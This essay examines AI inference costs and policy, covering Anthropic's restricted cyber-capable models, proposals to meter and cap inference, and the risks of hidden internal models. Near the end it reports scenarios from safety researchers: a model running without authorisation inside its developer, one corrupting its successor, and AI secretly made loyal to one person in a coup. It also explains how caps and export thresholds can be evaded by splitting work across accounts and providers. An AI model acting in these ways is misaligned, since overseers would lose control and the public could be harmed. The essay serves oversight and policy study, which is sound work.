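The price per token fell by 68% in seven months, while the models improved. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 69% and Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to The Decoder. Long agent sessions fell further in price because Anthropic also cut the price of cached text by 75% in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The hour of agent work that costs $29 at the June prices would have cost about $73 with Mythos Preview, assuming the same discount for cached text. With Fable 5.2, an hour with the same number of tokens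 costs about $13. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price drop comes from lower running costs and how much from a commercial decision.

Even the April price would have stopped few serious attackers. A thousand agent-hours spent breaking into one well-defended network would have cost about $73,000, which a criminal gang could recover from a single ransom. The price did not hold back defenders either. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. It promises them and later participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly among the first 50 or so participants, that is up to $2 million each, or about 27,000 agent-hours.

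In the spring, therefore, Anthropic's limits on access did more than the price to prevent misuse. The company said it was holding the model back because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and it didn't mention the cost of inference as a protection. It repeated this reason on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), when it gave access to about 150 more organisations. One week later Anthropic announced that its safeguards were ready and released Fable 5. Separate AI classifiers check each request to Fable 5, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers those that touch on hacking, biology or chemistry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so price can't explain why a stranger couldn't get help with a cyberattack from either.

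An even clearer test came later that month. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone. The department issued the order on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026). Outside use stopped for more than two weeks without any change in price.

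Scarce computing power limited some people's access. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for each use until it had enough capacity. This restricted hobbyists and small firms whatever their intentions, but an attacker with money could still pay by the token.

The fall in cost made the access restriction harder to maintain. By November, Opus 5.5, from the tier below Mythos, scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's hacking tests with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the top restricted model in September. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Anthropic product page with these scores, also shows that security teams now have to apply for advanced hacking abilities on Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic had to extend its checks to cheaper models to keep one capability restricted, much as Toner's inspectors would have to watch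 more and more land, and it can do this only for models it runs itself.

### What defenders did with the time

Organisations that could fix their own software made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme, reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

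Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 of these projects and estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. By late May it had reported about 530, and maintainers had patched 75. Many reports were only a few weeks old, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

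The backlog grew over the following months. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed. The security firm VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total since September but recorded only 15 more fixes (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

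Anthropic's figures for fixes are inconsistent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck review, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a higher count that Anthropic gave at the end of November, 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, which is still only about one in eight. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the public numbers also leave out everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. The numbers therefore understate what the programme achieved.

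The totals make some of the unfixed flaws look more serious than they are. In Garrity's analysis of findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

More or cheaper inference would not have cleared this backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announces free scans with the company's strongest models, and says the limit is the number of people who can check the results. Businesses using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The time Anthropic gained by restricting Mythos was therefore most useful to organisations that already had security staff.

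In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the buffer ends between December 2026 and June 2027. In January 2027, Anthropic also plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, from the 90 days its policy allowed in May, so volunteers will have less time to write each patch.

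## The argument for limiting and metering inference by policy

Anthropic decided for itself which customers could use the hacking abilities of its models, and it can drop those limits whenever it likes. Its competitors can set looser ones. Some researchers conclude that if the market doesn't keep powerful inference scarce and visible, governments should. Their proposals are meant to let a regulator find out who runs large amounts of inference and limit it where necessary. Most would not change the price of inference.

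### What training thresholds leave out

Current laws identify powerful models by the compute used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and imposes extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53, an AI safety law from 2025, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. These thresholds are easy to apply, and they let regulators focus on a few systems and leave the rest of the industry alone.

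Inference scaling weakens them, because a developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each answer. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference. The rule of thumb from his Forethought essay gives similar figures. The table applies that rule to a 10^24 FLOP model whose answers normally cost 10 cents.

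| Training compute to match | Extra inference needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (the EU line) | about 27 times | $2.70 |
| 10^26 FLOP (the California line) | about 700 times | $70 |
| 10^27 FLOP | about 19,000 times | $1,900 |

The last row is the least certain, because the gains from extra inference often level off before that point. The first row needs much less extra inference and resembles a real case. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, puts the training compute of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the EU threshold, yet R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

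The EU has a partial remedy. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out what the Act requires of the most advanced models, asks developers to account for inference compute, but those duties don't normally apply to a developer whose model stays below the threshold. The AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so it could reach a model like R1 if somebody notices the model first. According to Ord, California could not switch to a test of capabilities under SB 53.

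Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use a lot of inference, but worries that this would make the rule less clear, when clarity is its main merit. He wants to keep training thresholds because the models with the most training compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. The thresholds can therefore still identify frontier models, but they are much worse at identifying a somewhat less capable model that an attacker runs at great expense on a few tasks.

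### Declaring, testing and logging inference

Caparelli Piochi would deal with this by adding three duties to the EU Code. Developers would declare the maximum reasoning a customer can buy in one call, and auditors would check the declaration against signed technical specifications and logs. Developers would also test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. Tests at a lower setting can mislead, since small models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger at standard settings. In high-risk applications, developers would keep the model's full written reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

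The declaration would be easy to get around if it covered only single calls. With a ceiling of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 300 calls can use 30 million tokens on one task. A user who runs the task 1,000 times and keeps the best result can use 30 billion. Caparelli Piochi recognises the problem and describes a hacking agent that would pass a dangerous-capability test in isolation but, once deployed, can search the web for newly published flaws and try one attack after another. Developers would therefore have to test agents on whole tasks, with tools and repeated attempts.

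At $1,900 an answer, such a test with 500 questions would cost $950,000. A large developer can afford that, but a university that wants to check the results may not be able to.

The logs help auditors only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and Caparelli Piochi concedes that researchers haven't solved this problem. The proposal would make developers disclose two practices that can make the written reasoning less accurate: letting a model reason in internal numbers instead of text, and rewarding it in training for how its reasoning looks. The proposal does not cover distillation. For open-weight models, whose developers don't control the computers that run them, it asks only for a statement in the model's documentation.

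### Which tools already exist

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen are "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Two more are two to three years away, another two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The table shows the measures most relevant to metering.

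| Measure | Who measures or limits what | Where | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts | The provider counts the tokens in each request, including hidden reasoning | The provider's service | Deployable |
| Account identity | The provider links each request to an authenticated account | The provider's service | Deployable |
| Usage caps | The provider limits each customer's requests and tokens per minute | The provider's service | Deployable |
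| Location limits | The provider records and restricts the region that serves a request | The provider's data centres | Deployable |
| Attestation | Hardware signs a statement of what is running in a sealed environment | The data centre's processors | 2 to 3 years |
| Output certificates | Hardware signs a link between the input, the model and the answer | The data centre's processors | 5 to 10 years |
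| Cryptographic proofs | The provider proves that a particular model produced the answer | Attached to each answer | 5 to 10 years |
| Energy metering | The data centre works out the electricity used by each request | The data centre's power meters | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the measures and agreed exactly on five. Ansari separately assesses whether each measure would stop a determined opponent, which a "deployable" rating does not imply. Of the 20 measures, 13 are adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against the best-resourced users, such as intelligence services. Against a state that runs the data centre itself, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate, because nearly all the measures depend on the operator's cooperation.

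### Identity checks, reports and caps

The best-known proposal borrows from banking. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari discusses, argued that the US government should require companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development to verify their customers' identities. This is relatively simple for training, where a few large customers book thousands of chips for months. It is harder for inference, because providers serve far more customers and software sends many of the requests in small pieces. Inference providers already authenticate accounts, but Ansari notes that this falls short of the identity checks regulators require of banks.

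A government could limit the burden by requiring full checks only for customers who spend above a threshold, say $10,000 a month. At $30 an hour, the long network break-in attempt described earlier costs $30,000 and the mass fraud costs $15 million, so both customers would have to identify themselves if they did the work within a month. The single attack plan costs $300, so its author would stay anonymous. The threshold would also have to fall with prices. An agent session with Fable 5.2 costs $13 an hour, which reduces the cost of the same break-in attempt to $13,000. If the price halved again, the attempt would fall below the threshold.

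Providers could also report large inference runs to a regulator, as the revoked US executive order required for large training runs. But "large" is hard to define. A model with 40 billion active parameters does about 80 billion operations per token, so a billion-token answer takes roughly 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. If regulators set the reporting threshold low enough to include that answer, they would also receive reports on many ordinary businesses, since 33 agents each generating 50 tokens a second produce about a billion tokens in a week. The total alone doesn't show whether a customer used all those tokens on one problem or spread them over thousands of routine ones, so a useful report would also have to describe the work.

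Usage caps need no new technical systems, because AI providers already limit usage. Anthropic limits customers in its lowest paid tier to 30,000 input tokens a minute and allows up to 10 million in a higher tier, according to Ansari. The typical agent described earlier sends about 300,000 input tokens a minute, nearly all of them cached. The higher limit therefore allows about 33 such agents if cached tokens count toward it, and about 3,000 if they don't. A regulator who wanted to cap the number of agents would first have to settle details like this.

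Providers use these caps to share out capacity and prevent abuse, but a government could order lower ones for particular models. A cap would slow mass fraud or surveillance. It would do little against an attacker who needs only ten agent-hours, because a cap low enough to stop that attacker would make the service useless to businesses. It would also hinder defenders, who need many agent-hours to search their own software for flaws. An exemption for approved defenders would bring back the identity checks.

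### Checking what the chips run

In all these proposals, the regulator has to trust the provider's own records. Ansari points out that even the location logs show only where a provider admitted and routed a request, not which chip processed it.

Technical verification would replace some of that trust. In attestation, the model runs in a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't alter unnoticed. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code and model it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature. Google sells this kind of sealed computing, and Nvidia has built it into its H100 and B200 chips. But none of the four providers includes it in its main model service. Ansari attributes this to commercial decisions rather than missing technology, so attestation could be ready in two to three years.

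Cryptographic proofs would go further, because the provider could prove that a particular model produced an answer without showing anyone the model or the prompt. Researchers have done this with small models, but for a frontier model the proof would take orders of magnitude more computation than would be practical for a commercial service.

Attestation matters most when the regulator has good reason to doubt the operator, for example if two rival governments agreed to limit their inference. But Ansari rates it as only partly effective against a state that runs its own data centres. Inspectors also cannot learn about undeclared chips from another chip's signed statement, so they would still need to know how many chips exist and where they are.

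### Limits on remote access to chips

Governments can also restrict who gets large amounts of computing power, whatever they run on it. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but for years a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS concluded that the controls did not apply to cloud computing, and confirmed that view in 2014.

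BIS narrowed the exemption in November 2026. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies access to such data centres.

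The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

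"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, which cost about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each. That is about 30 times as many chips as it takes to hold a stolen trillion-parameter model. The rule can restrict a company that wants to serve millions of people or run thousands of agents, but a small group of attackers would stay far below the limit.

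The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt too. To apply that second exemption, somebody has to know whether rented chips are running a recommendation system or a language model, and counting the chips doesn't show which. Ansari's list includes one tool for classifying workloads, which records the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that each request activates, but no provider in the study offers it yet.

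Suppliers reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the market-research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Some of this may be a response to the smuggling scandal around Nvidia rather than to the rule. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a gap remains, because a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

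### Spreading inference across sites and providers

Ord's main objection to these policies is that inference is easier to spread out than training, because separate instances don't need to exchange data. He expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more companies become able to supply inference.

The BIS rule's limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company training a model on 3,000 H100s would need linked sites, so its supplier would need a licence. But the company could run agents on 3,000 H100s by renting 600 from each of five unconnected operators. Each operator would stay below the limit as Morrison Foerster describes it, and the agents would work just as well.

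Customers can also evade a usage cap or reporting threshold by splitting a job across accounts. A billion-token job split over 100 accounts comes to 10 million tokens per account, or about 56 hours of work for one agent, which would look normal at most software companies. Banks have long dealt with customers who break up large payments to avoid a report, and their experience suggests a remedy in which providers use the same identifier for each customer and send their counts to one place, where the regulator could add them together. This works only if the identity checks are good. An unauthorized reseller who buys access in bulk would defeat the count by hiding the real users.

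Ord's objection matters more for some models than for others. Anthropic's closed models are available only from the company and a few large cloud providers, so a regulator could combine the counts with a handful of agreements. But any company with enough chips can serve an open-weight model, and some networks split a single request among computers owned by strangers. Ansari finds that when someone runs such a model on their own machine, no shared system could monitor it and only hardware controls remain. Metering can therefore cover the strongest closed models fairly well, but its coverage ends when an open-weight model becomes as capable.

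Fixed limits also weaken over time. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If inference became more efficient at the same rate, then three years from now 750 H100s could do the work of about 20,000 today. BIS would have to lower its limit regularly to keep it equally strict, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

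### Privacy and cost

A record of inference can show that a particular person asked about a pregnancy, a debt or a crime, whereas a record of a training run shows that a company used many chips for several months. Ansari therefore expects privacy law to hinder monitoring of inference more than monitoring of training, and finds that the legal rules lag behind the technology. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can opt out of having their content stored. A duty to keep full logs would end that option for the customers it covered, who might include hospitals and law firms that opted out to protect other people's secrets.

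Regulators could avoid most of this by collecting only the account, the model and the number of tokens, which is much less intrusive but also less informative. A company searching for a new antibiotic and a group searching for a new toxin may use the same model for the same number of hours. Providers could keep the text for a limited period and let an investigator read it only if the token counts or an automatic classifier gives a specific reason. This protects most customers as long as false alarms are rare.

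Money is a smaller obstacle for the basic measures, since large providers already count tokens. Storing text is also cheap. An agent that writes 180,000 tokens an hour produces less than a megabyte, so the output of a million agent-hours would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Verifying customers and investigating alarms costs more. A company with millions of accounts can spread that expense, but a small firm that hosts open-weight models may struggle. If strict rules drove such firms out of business, a few large companies would provide more of the world's inference, which would make metering easier but reduce competition.

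### A trial of metering

Ansari's ratings come from documents and published research, so they can't show whether a regulator who collected all these records would notice a dangerous project, but a trial could. Five providers, including one that hosts open-weight models, could send their token counts to a central office for six months. A team of testers with real money and cover identities would run harmless jobs that use inference in the same pattern as a harmful project, such as 1,000 agent-hours spent breaking into a practice network. The office would know that the trial included tests, but not when they would run or who the testers were.

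The testers would run some jobs from one account, split others across 100 accounts at one provider, and split others across all five providers. They would run a final group on rented chips with an open-weight model, where the office would see only the hours of chip time. In half the weeks, chosen at random, each provider would rely on its existing abuse detection and the office would receive nothing. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether the pooled counts helped the office find anything the providers would have missed.

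False alarms and speed matter as well as the share of jobs found. Suppose the five providers have a million customers between them and the office finds 18 of 20 test jobs, but wrongly flags one customer in a thousand. It would then have to investigate 1,018 customers and open the records of 1,000 who had done nothing wrong. With 33 agents, an attack that needs 1,000 agent-hours takes about 30 hours, so a monthly report could help the police find the attacker but could not prevent the attack.

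Metering would pass if the office found most of the split jobs before they finished, raised few enough false alarms for its staff to check, and did clearly better than the providers alone. If the office found the jobs run from one account but missed those spread over five providers, Ord's objection would hold in practice, and a shared system of customer identity would have to come before any reporting rule. If it missed only the jobs on rented chips, the providers' counts would be good enough, but regulators would need to extend metering to the companies that rent out the hardware.

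## The argument that scarce AI concentrates power and hides the strongest systems

The case against expensive AI is that high running costs may leave the strongest systems to a few rich organisations and give developers a reason not to release them at all. Providers can meter their customers' use, but a developer that runs its own best model in its own data centre has no provider to count its tokens or check its identity.

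### Better answers for those who can pay

When developers improved AI mainly through pre-training, everyone who used a model got roughly the same quality. With inference scaling, customers who spend more get better answers. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times more for the versions of its models that used the most inference, and concluded that the era when everyone had similar AI was over.

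Extra inference can decide a lawsuit or a takeover battle even if it makes only a modest difference on benchmarks, such as the eight points between Fable 5.1's lowest and highest effort levels. One side can win by finding a single argument that the other missed. At $30 an hour, a side with $300,000 can buy 10,000 hours of agent work, and a side with $3,000 can buy 100.

Raising the price to $3,000 an hour leaves that ratio unchanged, since the two budgets then buy 100 hours and one hour. The harm comes when one side can no longer buy the minimum hours a job needs. If reading the case documents takes 50 agent-hours, both sides can afford it at the lower price, but only the richer side can at $3,000 an hour.

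The widest gap may be between AI companies and everybody else. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. In Ord's example of a small model matching a much larger one, that much extra inference makes up for 1,000 times less training compute. But Wildeford's figure is very rough, and the gains from extra inference may level off before compute reaches that level.

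Ord also gives a reason to expect less concentration among the companies that sell AI. Selling large language models has been like selling software, with a huge upfront cost and a low cost for each extra customer, which favours a few big firms. If more of the cost moves from training to serving, size becomes less of an advantage and smaller firms may be able to compete. Customers would then have more companies to choose from but would still have to pay for the inference.

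### Small groups with large AI workforces

Unequal access could become a political danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. In this scenario, AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. With advanced AI, a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to one person, or secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people use. A small group could also keep the most dangerous capabilities to itself. Forethought expects rising development costs to concentrate frontier AI in fewer organizations, and warns that a chief executive or senior official could demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity.

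High running costs make part of this scenario less likely. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies. That is possible only if each copy is fairly cheap. At $3,000 an hour each, running a million agents around the clock would cost $26 trillion a year, so a would-be dictator would still need human soldiers and clerks.

Other routes to power need fewer copies. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, and that a group with exclusive access to strong hacking abilities might take over military robots already in use. If the hacking took 100,000 agent-hours, it would cost $300 million at the higher price. A large AI company could pay that, but few of the organisations that might try to stop it could spend as much on defence. Forethought's main remedy for exclusive access is to share the capabilities with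 several independent groups, which high running costs make more expensive.

### Why a developer might not sell its best model

In a comment on Kidd's January 2025 post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern explains how cost alone could keep a model private. A developer can train the next model on an expensive model's successful solutions, with the dead ends removed, so that it needs less searching. A chip can't do this work while it is serving customers.

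Gwern writes that a developer has a reason not to deploy a model at all if deploying it costs 1,000 times more than before. The developer can keep training until a better model costs only 100 times more to deploy, then ten times more, and eventually less than the original. Outsiders may never see the models in between, just as Go players did not see the half-trained versions of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Gwern also expects the gains from longer searches to run out quickly, so a developer soon needs a smarter model to guide the search.

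This incentive can be strong. Suppose a model needs $1,000 of inference per answer and customers have 10 million questions, so answering them all would cost $10 billion. If the developer instead spends $1 billion on a million training examples, and the resulting model answers equally well for $10, the 10 million answers cost another $100 million. Making customers wait for the cheaper model therefore saves the developer nearly $9 billion.

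However, the developer earns nothing from those customers while they wait, and it needs revenue to pay for its chips. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had bothered to sell o1-pro, an expensive version of o1, when it could have used the compute to train a successor. He gave Anthropic as an example of a company that did keep a model private, writing that it had "apparently" used an unreleased large model to train a smaller one.

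Readers of the comment raised other doubts. The method needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. Developers have one for computer programs and formal proofs, but one reader couldn't see how they would check a book summary or a proof written in English. Another expected competitors to copy the method, perhaps by hiring staff or using spies. Then no single company could keep the capability to itself, but the public and the government might still not know it existed.

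### What outsiders can't see

Inference that a developer uses during training counts towards the EU's compute threshold, but Ord notes that the threshold triggers oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. He argues that a company could therefore make its leading model much more intelligent without outsiders knowing. Politicians and voters couldn't try the model, which would make it harder to build support for new rules. They also couldn't tell whether progress was speeding up so much that emergency measures were necessary.

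This is the opposite of Ord's hope that politicians might watch a very expensive AI at the United Nations before anyone could deploy it widely. Either outcome is possible at the same high price, and the developer decides which one happens.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models undermine human control, expects developers to use the most advanced systems inside their own companies first. It found that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the usual pre-release tests with crash tests for cars. Crash tests make sense because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can be dangerous before it has any customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026)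 gives two examples of this danger, a misaligned model that starts running without authorisation inside the company and one that tries to corrupt the model that will replace it.

AI companies now have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, so looking only at public models can make progress seem slower than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from the company. Its main result, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump when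 Mythos appeared. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty, but it makes it much harder to argue that the pace hasn't changed.

Anthropic's public statements also differed from its private ones. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But the review also considers it plausible that the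 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so a warning might have been due while the public had the less complete account.

### The price of an outside test

High inference costs also make it harder to test a model independently. If an agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 one-hour tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $30 an hour, the test costs $90,000, which a university might manage with a grant, but at $3,000 an hour it costs $9 million.

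In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of Ord's essays, a reader asked him whether running agents would take up a growing share of the cost of safety testing. Ord said he had only weak evidence of a noisy trend, but he thought the amount of compute that testers could usefully spend was probably growing faster than they could add staff. He also suggested that rising costs might affect safety tests less than measurements of how long a task AI can complete, because those measurements need longer and longer tasks.

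A developer can remove testers' inference costs by giving them free access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. For this investigation, access to internal records and staff interviews mattered more than the price of inference. Free tokens also make testers depend on the developer, who can decide how many to provide, and testers can't examine a model that the developer won't show to anyone, whatever their budget.

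### The release pause of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause widened the gap between the company's internal and public models, since its staff may work with models that the public can't try while the pause lasts.

Gwern predicted this outcome, but for a different reason. Anthropic is worried about misuse, as it was with the restricted release of Mythos, so cheaper inference wouldn't end the pause. Amodei also announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delays the internal use Gwern had in mind, but only briefly compared with the months he expected a training cycle to take.

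Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. That delay postpones a new model and doesn't hide an existing one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, one company's secrecy can't mislead outsiders for long, because a competitor will soon release something similar. But if the leading companies all hold back their best models, outsiders won't have competitors' releases to judge by either.

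### Inspectors inside the companies

People who favour scarcity can answer that a few operators are much easier to inspect than thousands. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. A small nonprofit could not have done this at 1,000 companies. But the number of frontier developers depends heavily on the cost of training, so this is more an argument for having few developers than for making each use of a model expensive.

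Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The aim is for evaluators to understand Anthropic's systems about as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

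OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an agreed scope for each group and a secure environment at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including those for deception.

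OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

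METR's access at Anthropic was deeper, but the public saw much less than METR did. In the study of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss, but readers can't check its reasoning.

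*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

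These ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, it said the company's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). METR's lack of authority is harder to answer, because it can publish a warning but only Anthropic or a government can act on it. Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators as well as testing and audits. Such a law could give evaluators rights that a company can't withdraw.

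### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

Ord wants companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them soon. Forethought would also have them disclose how they use their compute. Companies would need to report what each model costs to run as well before outsiders could tell whether high running costs keep the strongest systems hidden.

| What companies would report for each frontier model | Expected pattern if high cost hides AI |
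|---|---|
| Dates of first internal use and general release | The models that cost most to run stay private longest |
| Cost per task on both dates | Companies release a model after its cost has fallen sharply |
| Share of inference compute used by staff and by customers | The staff's share rises when a new model is expensive to run |
| Scores of the best internal and best public models on the same tests | The gap grows when the cost of running new models rises |

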